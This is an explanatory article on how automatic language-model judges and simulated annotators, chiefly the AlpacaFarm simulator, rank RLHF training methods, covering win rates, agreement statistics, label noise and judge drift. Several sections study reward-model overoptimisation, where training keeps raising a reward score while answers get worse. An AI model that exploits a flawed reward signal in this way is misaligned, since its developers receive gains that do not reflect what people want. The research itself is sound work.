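# Automatic preference judges for instruction-following models, and how reliably they rank RLHF methods

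## What does it mean to rank training methods with an automatic judge?

An instruction-following model is a language model that responds to requests in ordinary language, such as to explain a term or draft a letter. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, does not produce such a model by itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and fragments of a calendar page. Tülu 3 405B, which received further training, answers in two short sentences and stops.

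Part of that further training uses preferences, which are judgments developers collect about which of two answers is better. There are several methods for improving a model with these judgments, and finding out which works best requires training a model with each and comparing the answers. Human judges are slow and cost money, so researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Ranking training methods with an automatic judge means ordering them by how it judges their models' answers.

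### Learning from examples and from preferences

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to predict good answers to requests, word by word. Training on preferences comes afterwards. Lambert explains that preferences apply to whole answers and show the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators, and it gives the standard set-up. For an instruction x, the SFT model produces two answers, y₀ and y₁. An annotator picks one, and the dataset records the pick as z, which is 0 or 1. By assumption, the annotator picks, with some noise, the answer that scores higher on a reward function R, which nobody observes directly. Every method tries to raise R using only the recorded picks.

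Many methods begin by training a reward model, which learns from the picks to score any single answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each request from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration applies best-of-n to new instructions and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.

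Lambert notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has become a common name for several overlapping approaches. This broad sense is useful for comparing them, and it includes DPO and best-of-n, though neither strictly involves reinforcement learning. He places preference training today alongside a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Those tasks hardly need a judge, unlike requests for advice or a draft letter, which have no answer key.

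### Why open-ended answers need a comparison

Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, which makes them easy to score and repeat. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the public site now called Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They object that questions with a fixed key are not open-ended, that fixed test sets can leak into training data, and that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer.

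Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, score an answer by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. They work no better here. For example, one of the test instructions used by Dubois and colleagues asks for toys that encourage imaginative play. An answer that recommends wooden blocks and dressing-up clothes shares almost no words with one that recommends puppets and a toy kitchen, yet both may be good.

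The remaining option is to ask people which answer is better. Arena has voters choose between two answers because it would be hard to make so many people use the same scoring scale. Human judgments are expensive, however. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 crowdworkers, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and paid a median of $21 an hour. Preference labels for 10,000 training instructions were a one-time cost of $3,000. Evaluating each model on 805 instructions cost another $242, so testing twenty settings of a single method would cost $4,840. Their simulated evaluator cost about $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for people. Researchers have mostly chosen the less expensive option. According to *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025), more than 90% of recent work on preference optimisation reports results only from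 AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that uses a language model as judge.

### From one verdict to a win rate

Pairwise evaluation starts with a fixed set of instructions and a reference model's fixed answers to them. The model under test answers the same instructions. For each one, the judge receives a prompt with the instruction and both answers, without the models' names. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) use a short prompt to tell the judge that it is an impartial evaluator, ask it "Which response better serves the user's request?", and require a justification of at most three sentences and a last line with the verdict A, B or tie. They run each comparison twice with the answers in swapped order, since position alone can sway a judge. A model wins if the judge picks it both times, and any other outcome counts as a tie.

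The win rate is the average score over all instructions, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie (usually) as one half. A model with 380 wins, 40 ties and 385 losses on 805 instructions has a win rate of (380 + 20) / 805, or 49.7%. The standard error from sampling alone is about 1.7 percentage points, so two methods whose win rates differ by three points could easily be equally good.

The researcher ranks methods by repeating the procedure with a model trained with each and sorting the methods by win rate. Each model is compared only with the reference, so the choice of reference matters. Xu and colleagues note that if the reference is far stronger than two test models, both have win rates near zero and the evaluation cannot separate them.

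Arena has no single reference. Many different pairs of models meet there, and the site needs a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by giving each model i a strength θᵢ and setting

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

A fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Leaderboards often show these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) converts a strength θ to a rating with Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 comparisons in 100, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

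### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two people tossing coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if the judge and the person chose independently, each at their own overall rates. Suppose they each choose the first answer in 50 of 100 comparisons and agree in 70. Expected chance agreement is 50%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If they instead each choose the longer answer in 90 of 100 comparisons, expected chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so an observed agreement of 82% gives κ = 0.

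A rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of methods matches the human ranking, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose people rank four methods in the order PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration, SFT, and a judge swaps the top two. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that flip, divided by the total number of pairs. Four methods form six pairs and the swap flips one, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho depends on how far each method moves. It is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is a method's change in rank and n is the number of methods. Here two methods move one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a tau from one paper is not directly comparable with a rho from another.

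Both measures ignore how far apart the models' ratings are. Kargi and Salinas compared eight judges with human votes on 55 Arena models. The judges' rank correlations (ρ) with the human votes ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge.

### Verdicts, systems and methods

A judge can match people on single answers, on the order of finished models or on the order of training methods.

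| Level | What the judge and people have to agree on | What changes when people take over |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The better of two given answers | One verdict |
| System | The order of finished models | All the verdicts |
| Method | The order of training methods | All the verdicts and the feedback used in training |

A judge that is usually right about individual comparisons can still rank systems wrongly. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) explains that counting a judge's errors doesn't show how they are distributed across systems. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 45% of comparisons. A judge that is right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes all favour A, gives A a win rate of 55% and reverses the order. A judge that is right only 60% of the time, but is equally likely to err whichever system people prefer, gives A a win rate of 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 49%. This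 greatly understates B's lead, but with enough comparisons the judge will still rank B first.

Judges with weak individual verdicts have produced both good and bad rankings. The eight judges in Kargi and Salinas's study had high rank correlations despite kappas of only 0.15 to 0.23. Han and Kim tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine systems. The median kappa was similar, at 0.22, but tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, meaning the judges reversed between 2 and 15 of the 36 system pairs. GPT-6 Luna did worst, which may be partly because it ran with reasoning switched off. Excluding that judge, the median tau was still only 0.78.

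These kappas probably understate how good the judges are. Han and Kim kept only comparisons in which the voter had named a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and each human verdict was one user's vote. In Kargi and Salinas's data, judge and voter agreed 72% to 78% of the time when both named a winner. The judges with higher kappas in Han and Kim's study also ranked the systems better, but kappa alone does not determine how well a judge ranks systems. A kappa of 0.20 went with a rho of 0.78 among Han and Kim's nine systems and with 0.97 among Kargi and Salinas's 55 models.

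The mix of systems being ranked also limits what we can infer about training methods. Models on a leaderboard differ in size, age and origin, while models from rival training methods often share a base and score within a point or two of each other. Suppose a judge ranks ten systems in the same order as humans, except that it reverses four close variants that are adjacent in the human ranking. Only 6 of the 45 pairs are then reversed, so tau is still 0.73 and rho 0.88, but a researcher relying on the judge to compare the four variants would get every comparison wrong.

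Xu and colleagues measured how agreement between automatic and human rankings changes when the models are close in quality. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which adjusts for answer length, reached a tau of 0.87 with Arena over all leaderboard models. Tau was 0.73 for pairs within 10 points of each other and 0.20 for pairs within 2 points, and papers typically report gains of roughly 2 points on this benchmark. Some of that fall is unavoidable because the human ranking is itself least certain where models are close. Pairs of leaderboard models are also only a stand-in for two methods applied to one base model. Even so, a high overall correlation gives little support to a claim that one method beats another by two points.

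Even a judge that ordered all existing models as people do could misrank training methods. In a simulated experiment, artificial preferences are also used for training, and a method may respond to them differently than to human ones. In the simulator built by Dubois and colleagues, PPO raised the win rate from 37% for the SFT model to 47%. When people evaluated that same PPO model, they gave it 43%, against 44% for the SFT model. Yet when the researchers trained PPO afresh on human preferences, people gave the new model 55%. The simulator's ranking of PPO above SFT therefore held for the method when it was trained on human preferences, although people did not rate the simulator-trained PPO model above the SFT model.

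Dubois and colleagues test their simulator by comparing two rankings of the same training methods. For the first, they train models on simulated preferences and rank the methods by simulated verdicts. For the second, they train models on human preferences and rank the methods by human verdicts. The simulator succeeds if both rankings put the methods in the same order, even if the win rates differ or the models trained on simulated preferences are poor.

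## How are human preferences simulated with a language model?

In their AlpacaFarm simulator, Dubois and colleagues used the same simulated annotators to label the training pairs and to judge the finished models. The only difference was that they added random errors to the training labels.

### Thirteen annotators built on three models

The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, producing 10,000 pairs to label.

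Each simulated annotator was a prompt for one of three OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT or the older Davinci003. The prompt contained guidelines on what makes a good answer, worked examples, the instruction and the two answers. The researchers shuffled the answers because the models often preferred whichever came first. To save money, they had GPT-4 label up to five pairs per request. ChatGPT often failed to choose, replying, for example, that neither answer was better, so the researchers made words like "Neither" and "Both" less probable in its output and asked it for a short explanation with a true-or-false verdict.

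A model given a single prompt labels a pair much the same way every time, whereas people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. To imitate disagreement between people, Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators and chose among them at random. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. They differed in the examples in their prompts, their output format and how many pairs they labelled at once. One GPT-4 annotator was prompted to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. All 13 ran at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so the same annotator could label a pair differently on a second try.

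Most of the variety came from the choice of model, and annotators built on the same model tended to agree whatever their prompts. This could be a problem for anyone who repeats the method with newer models, because a pool of them might vary less than a group of people. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 sampled comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%.

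### Why flip a quarter of the labels?

To imitate people's inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues also reversed 25% of the training labels at random. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which matched the original label. They paid only for the other half of the labels, so 1,000 training labels cost $6, half the price of 1,000 evaluation verdicts and a fiftieth of the price of human labels. According to Stanford CRFM, the team's research centre, simulating the whole RLHF process cost $200 and took 24 hours.

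Flips would serve no purpose in the final evaluation. Suppose a model's answer beats the reference model's in a share w of comparisons. If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, 75% of its wins remain wins and 25% of its losses become wins, so its measured win rate is

0.75w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.5w.

A higher w always gives a higher result, so the ranking stays the same, but the differences are half as large. Win rates of 47% and 37% would become 48.5% and 43.5%. Since the sampling error hardly changes, it would take about four times as many comparisons to tell the two models apart.

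The same formula applies to the training labels. An answer that people prefer 60% of the time would still win 55% of the time after the flips, so a reward model with unlimited labels for every pair could recover the original order of the answers. But Dubois and colleagues had 10,000 pairs with one label each, which is too few to average out the flips, and the reward model learns some flipped labels as if they were real preferences.

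These mistakes matter more in training than in a win rate. A win rate averages hundreds of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel. Best-of-n sampling picks the single answer with the highest score, which is disproportionately likely to be one that the reward model overrates. PPO also moves the language model towards overrated answers, but over many small steps.

Flipping labels also shrinks the differences between the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2. The flips reduce this to a 70% preference and a difference of about 0.85. The right strength for PPO's penalty on drifting from the SFT model depends on the scale of these scores. Dubois and colleagues chose 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. A researcher who tunes a method in the simulator therefore can't simply copy its settings to an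 experiment with human labels.

### Overoptimisation before AlpacaFarm

The main reason for adding noise was to reproduce overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this effect using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell.

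To describe the curve, they measured how far the optimised model's answers had moved from those of the starting model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 and best-of-1024 about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n follows

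R = d(α − βd),

where α describes how quickly the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines from there. For PPO, the second term contains the logarithm of d instead, giving R = d(α − β ln d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More training labels also gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

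Gao and colleagues also considered whether random error could explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true score and the noise vary equally, choosing answers with higher reward model scores still raises the true score, on average by half as much. Simple noise therefore makes optimisation less effective without making answers worse. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model might keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

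### The overoptimisation experiment

Dubois and colleagues tested whether win rates would rise and then fall with their simulator as they do with human feedback. They trained models with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration on three sets of labels: from people, from the 13 annotators with flips, and from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They increased the number of PPO steps or the value of n, and tracked the win rate as the reward model's score went up. People judged the models trained on human labels, the 13 annotators without flips judged those trained on the noisy labels, and the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on its own labels.

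Win rates rose and then fell with both human labels and the noisy simulated labels. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run in both cases, and the best n for best-of-n was around 16. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 scored far higher than PPO. People had preferred PPO, with a win rate of 55% against 51% for best-of-n, so a researcher relying on the GPT-4 prompt would have chosen the wrong method and optimised it for much too long.

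Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed this. Dubois and colleagues measured agreement by comparing an annotator's choice with the majority vote of three people. They measured variance as the share of cases in which one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, so an annotator that always labels a case the same way has zero variance. The table combines these measurements with the training results. The agreement figure for the annotators with flips is calculated from the formula above.

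| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Variance | Did win rates eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 annotators with 25% flips | about 57.5% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 annotators without flips | 65% | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | No |

Another GPT-4 prompt reached 68% agreement with the majority vote, more than a person did. The annotators with flips had the lowest agreement of all, but they were the only one of the three simulated sources to reproduce the fall. Agreement with the majority vote measures how often an annotator picks the most common choice. A perfect predictor of the majority would score 100% but would imitate an individual person poorly, because a person departs from the majority about a third of the time.

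To find out which noise mattered, the researchers trained more reward models and compared them using best-of-n. Win rates kept rising with the 13 annotators alone and with the GPT-4 prompt alone. Adding random preference flips to either made win rates fall, most strongly for the 13 annotators. Varying the models and prompts therefore contributed much less to the fall than the random flips did.

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused overoptimisation. Because they tuned the simulator to produce this effect, the match with human results is only weak evidence that the simulator works in general. The variance figures don't settle the question either, since the simulated annotators varied more than people by 0.08 with flips and less by 0.09 without them. The independent test is whether the simulator ranks training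 methods as people do, because the flip rate wasn't chosen to produce that result.

Overoptimisation can occur without noisy labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model labelled every pair without error, and the gold score still fell. Noisy labels probably matter because they make the reward model less accurate, as would making it smaller or training it on less data. The GPT-4 prompt was easy to imitate, so 10,000 labels may have been enough to keep its reward model reliable over the range that Dubois and colleagues tested. They also changed the judge along with the labels, so it is unclear whether human judges would have found a decline where the GPT-4 prompt's judgements showed none.

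The amount of data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows, they find that the gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Once the divergence K exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation stops helping and risks overoptimisation. The useful divergence therefore grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs in place of people, and the formula fitted the results closely with and without noise in the labels. Simulated labels are cheap, but using many more than an experiment with people could afford would move the point at which optimisation starts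 to do harm, and the simulation would no longer match the experiment it was meant to predict.

Noise is useful only for predicting such an experiment. For a developer who just wants a good model from artificial feedback, the consistent annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt, was the better choice. When people judged the PPO models, the one trained with this prompt had a win rate of 50%, compared with 43% for the one trained with the noisy annotators.

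### Modelling disagreement between people

Random flips are a crude model of human disagreement because they affect every pair equally. Suppose 98% of people prefer one answer in a pair because the other contains an obvious mistake. In a second pair, the answers differ only in tone, and 60% of people prefer the first. A simulated annotator that always identifies the majority choice, but has 25% of its choices flipped, would favour the majority choice 75% of the time in both pairs, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Using 13 simulated annotators reduces this problem slightly, since they may also disagree more over tone than over mistakes.

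More recent work tries to learn where people disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes automatic judges fine-tuned to predict the whole distribution of human preferences. For the two pairs above, such a judge should output 98% and 60%, and a simulator could then draw each pair's label with the predicted probability. The noise would vary by pair, and nobody would have to choose a flip rate.

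A distribution still doesn't show which user holds which preference. If 60% of users like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, random draws give the right proportions, but successive labels from one simulated user would be inconsistent in a way that a real user's would not. This matters for methods that learn what individual users want, though not for those that pool all labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) takes the individual approach, aiming to learn how each annotator explains a label in writing.

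*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that language models' judgments may understate how much people disagree. It adds that some models of individual annotators come with explanations of why people differ, but that researchers have seldom checked these explanations against what the annotators do. To simulate RLHF, a judge that predicts disagreement accurately would also have to rank training methods as people do.

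### Choosing the test instructions

Comparing the finished models also required a set of test instructions. The public demo of Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model, received about 300,000 queries in March 2023, according to Dubois and colleagues. They couldn't publish these queries for privacy reasons, so they used them as a guide for combining existing test sets. The result has 805 instructions: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna.

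To check the combination, they read through the demo queries and picked 200, leaving out any with personal information, unsafe content or questions about the chatbot itself. The simulated evaluator then judged 11 systems on both sets. The win rates on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (r² = 0.97), so a linear relationship between them accounts for 97% of the variation in either set.

This is good evidence that the public instructions can replace the demo queries for broad comparisons. It is weaker evidence for close ones, because the systems varied widely, from untuned LLaMA 7B, with a win rate of 11% on the public set, to GPT-4, with 79%. With only 200 demo queries, each win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, larger than many differences between training methods. The same simulated evaluator judged both sets, so the check doesn't test whether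 people would agree with the evaluator. Dubois and colleagues add that the instructions, including those from the demo, are fairly simple and involve no follow-up questions.

### When the models behind the simulator change

A simulator built on commercial models works only while their developer keeps them available. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down Davinci003 on 4 January 2024, and the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that Dubois and colleagues name in their paper on 13 September 2024 and 26 March 2026. The original simulated annotators can no longer label new answers. The team published its preference data and trained models, so other researchers can still reuse the old labels, but a new method that generates its own answers needs new labels.

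Replacement models also get retired. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months after its release, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January retirements only three months ahead.

Models can also change without a new name. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) notes that OpenAI let researchers lock to dated versions, while Anthropic and Google did not for the models in that study. It is less clear how often unannounced changes affect judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges scored the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, and a preregistered test found no silent drift. Because this was a single short experiment, it offers little reassurance about a simulator that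 people use for years.

Even an announced change of model can have large effects on scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model gave higher scores on average, and 37% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the older version's top 30%, although some turnover would occur even between two runs of one version. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each.

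Those judges scored proposals one at a time. In a pairwise comparison, a general rise in scores would lift both answers and cancel out. A change in how answers rank would not cancel out, and Zhang and Yang point out that recalibrating the old scores cannot repair it. If a new model could no longer tell answers apart, its labels would be nearly random, and flipping 25% of them would leave a reward model almost nothing to learn.

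A fixed set of human-labelled examples can reveal such changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitoring method in which the current judge regularly rescores the same examples. Because the examples and their labels stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. The human labels that Dubois and colleagues published could serve this purpose. However, they cover only answers from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, so they may not show how a new annotator judges better answers.

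Checking agreement on these pairs would not be enough, because agreement did not identify the better simulator in the original experiment. Anyone who replaces the models also has to measure their variance again and find a new flip rate, since 25% was the lowest rate that worked for 13 specific prompts on three models that no longer exist. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends continual revalidation for automatic evaluation in general. Revalidating a training simulator is expensive, because repeating the original validation in full means training and judging models with human feedback again, the expense the simulator was built to avoid.

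## Do methods rank the same in simulation as with real people?

Dubois and colleagues tested whether their simulator ranks training methods as people do by training and judging the same methods twice, first with simulated annotators and then with crowdworkers. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This is the most direct evidence that a simulated ranking can match a human one, but only four of the ten models in the correlation were trained on preferences in the experiment.

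### The two experiments

Every method started from the SFT version of LLaMA 7B and learned from the same 10,000 pairs of answers. In the first experiment, the researchers trained and tuned each method on the noisy simulated labels. The 13 simulated annotators, this time with no labels flipped, then compared each model's answers with those of the reference model, Davinci003.

In the second experiment, crowdworkers labelled the pairs. The researchers used these labels to train new models with some of the methods, guided by the settings that had worked in simulation. Crowdworkers then compared the new models with Davinci003.

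The comparison covered PPO, DPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and three less familiar methods. Binary FeedME continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer from each pair. Binary reward conditioning fine-tunes on both answers, with a marker showing which one the annotator preferred, and later uses the "preferred" marker to request good answers. Quark samples new answers, groups them by reward model score, trains on the top group and repeats.

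For models that did not learn from the new labels, the two win rates in the table differ only in who judged the answers.

| Model or method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) | What changed between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 | Judges |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 | Judges |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | Labels and judges |
| DPO | 46.8 | none | |
| Best-of-n | 45.0 | 50.7 | Labels and judges |
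| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | Labels and judges |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 | Judges |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 | Judges |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 | Labels and judges |
| Quark | 35.6 | none | |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | none | |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 | Judges |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 | Judges |

The best-of-n row may mix two settings. Dubois and colleagues label it best-of-1024, but elsewhere they report a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, which they call their best result with human labels apart from PPO. The row's human win rate of 50.7% may therefore be for best-of-16.

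### How many training methods does the correlation cover?

The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 across all the models and 0.94 across those the researchers trained themselves. The table contains enough data to check both figures. The other calculations below use the same table and do not appear in the paper.

Ten models have both win rates, although the abstract refers to eleven. Two pairs swap places between the rankings: PPO with ChatGPT, and the two SFT models with each other. Four models therefore move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and

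ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (10 × 99) = 0.98.

Nobody retrained GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 or the original LLaMA for this experiment, so these four test the simulator only as a judge of finished models. They are also easy to rank, because their simulated win rates range from 11% to 79%. If the simulator had put these four in their correct positions and the other six in reverse order, the correlation would still have been 0.44.

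The simulated and human rankings of the six models that the researchers trained differ only in the order of the two SFT models, which gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders match the human order at least this closely (the identical order and the five that swap one pair of neighbours), so a simulator that ranked the models at random would do as well less than 1% of the time. Random ranking is an easy baseline to beat, however, since most researchers would have expected PPO to outperform the model it started from.

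The two SFT models learned from example answers rather than preference labels, so the researchers trained only PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and binary FeedME on both simulated and human feedback. The simulator ranked these four in the same order as people did, which would happen by chance 1 in 24 times. The order still matches with the 10,000-example SFT model included, which would happen by chance 1 in 120 times. This five-way comparison is probably the most useful because it also shows whether each method improved on the SFT model it started from.

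The simulator made no mistakes in ranking preference methods, but only 6 of the 21 pairs formed by the table's seven preference methods have human results to check against. Dubois and colleagues left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human evaluation because they had performed poorly in development. This saved money, but the experiment could not show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method. The omission of DPO matters more, because it tied with PPO in simulation and people might have preferred one of them. The conference version of the paper leaves DPO out of the table too.

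### What the win rates add to the ranking

People preferred PPO's answers to those of Davinci003, the reference model, 55.1% of the time, three standard errors above an even split. Simulated annotators preferred PPO's answers only 46.8% of the time, nearly two standard errors below an even split. People rated best-of-n about equal to Davinci003, while simulated annotators preferred Davinci003. A researcher using only simulated annotators would therefore have concluded that no method matched Davinci003.

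The correlation of 0.98 doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the reference model, Davinci003. Any model has a win rate of 50% against itself, which places Davinci003 third in simulation, behind GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and fifth with people, where it also falls behind PPO and best-of-n. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.95.

Part of the difference comes from the judges. The 10,000-example SFT model is the same in both experiments, yet people gave it a 44.3% win rate and the simulated annotators gave it 36.7%. Four of the 13 simulated annotators ran on Davinci003, the reference model. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favoured answers from their own model, so the simulation may have overrated the reference answers.

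The order of the top two methods is also uncertain. PPO led best-of-n by 1.8 points in simulation and by 4.4 points with people. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.5. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 1.8 points in nearly half of all such experiments, and by at least 4.4 points in about one in 13. The true standard error of the difference may be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same instructions. But the stated errors don't include chance variation between training runs, which could have made a second PPO run better or worse. Neither experiment firmly establishes that PPO beats best-of-n, though their agreement is mildly reassuring.

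Subtracting the win rate of the 10,000-example SFT model shows how much each method gained from preferences.

| Method | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-n | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The simulator predicted PPO's gain almost exactly but was less accurate for the lower-ranked methods. Expert iteration seemed to help in simulation, but its gain with people was too small to distinguish from zero. Binary FeedME seemed to make no difference in simulation, but people found the model clearly worse than the one it started from. These discrepancies could still be due to chance, because the difference between a simulated gain and a human one has a standard error of about 3.4 points. But a researcher using the simulator to decide whether each method was worth using, rather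 than just how it ranked, could have been wrong about two of the four.

Dubois and colleagues say that neither of the two swaps in the ranking is a major mistake. They would not expect more SFT data to make a model much worse, or a 7-billion-parameter model to be substantially better than ChatGPT. This is convincing for the SFT models, whose win rates are close in both experiments. It is less convincing for ChatGPT, which led PPO by 14.6 points in simulation and trailed it by 2.2 with people. The researchers point out that they asked ChatGPT for answers under 1,000 characters, and that both crowdworkers and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. That may explain how PPO could compete with ChatGPT, but not why people and the simulator disagreed, since both preferred longer answers.

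### Do people like the models trained in simulation?

In the main test, none of the models that people judged had learned from simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge two PPO models trained on simulated labels, one with labels from the noisy annotators and one with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. If people liked these models, a developer could skip human labels entirely.

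| Model | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT, no preference labels | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

PPO with noisy labels gained 10 points over SFT according to the simulated annotators, but people saw no improvement. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, PPO gained 6 points, a little over half its gain with human labels. In their summary of the project, Dubois and colleagues warn that this kind of transfer "can be brittle".

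The simulator ranked PPO correctly, even though its own PPO model did poorly with other judges. The ranking probably held because each experiment used the same source of preferences for training and judging. A win rate then mostly measures how well a method learns that source's preferences. PPO did this best with both sources, even though their preferences differed somewhat. If this explanation is right, a simulated ranking can be correct as long as the methods that learn one set of preferences well also learn another well. Four methods are limited evidence for that assumption.

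Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between a simulator's faithfulness and the performance of the models it trains. The noise that reproduces overoptimisation also makes the labels poor for training. They therefore recommend noisy annotators for choosing a method that will later be used with human labels, and a single consistent annotator for training a model that will go directly to users.

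The simulation is "faithful" only in a narrow sense. PPO trained on simulated labels reached a win rate of 43%, but it would have reached about 55% if those labels resembled human labels in every respect. Training on the noisy labels reproduced the rise and fall in performance seen with human feedback, but it did not teach the model what people wanted. Some of this trade-off may come from flipping a quarter of the labels, which made them less accurate than a typical crowdworker's. A simulator with more realistic errors might both predict method rankings and train good models.

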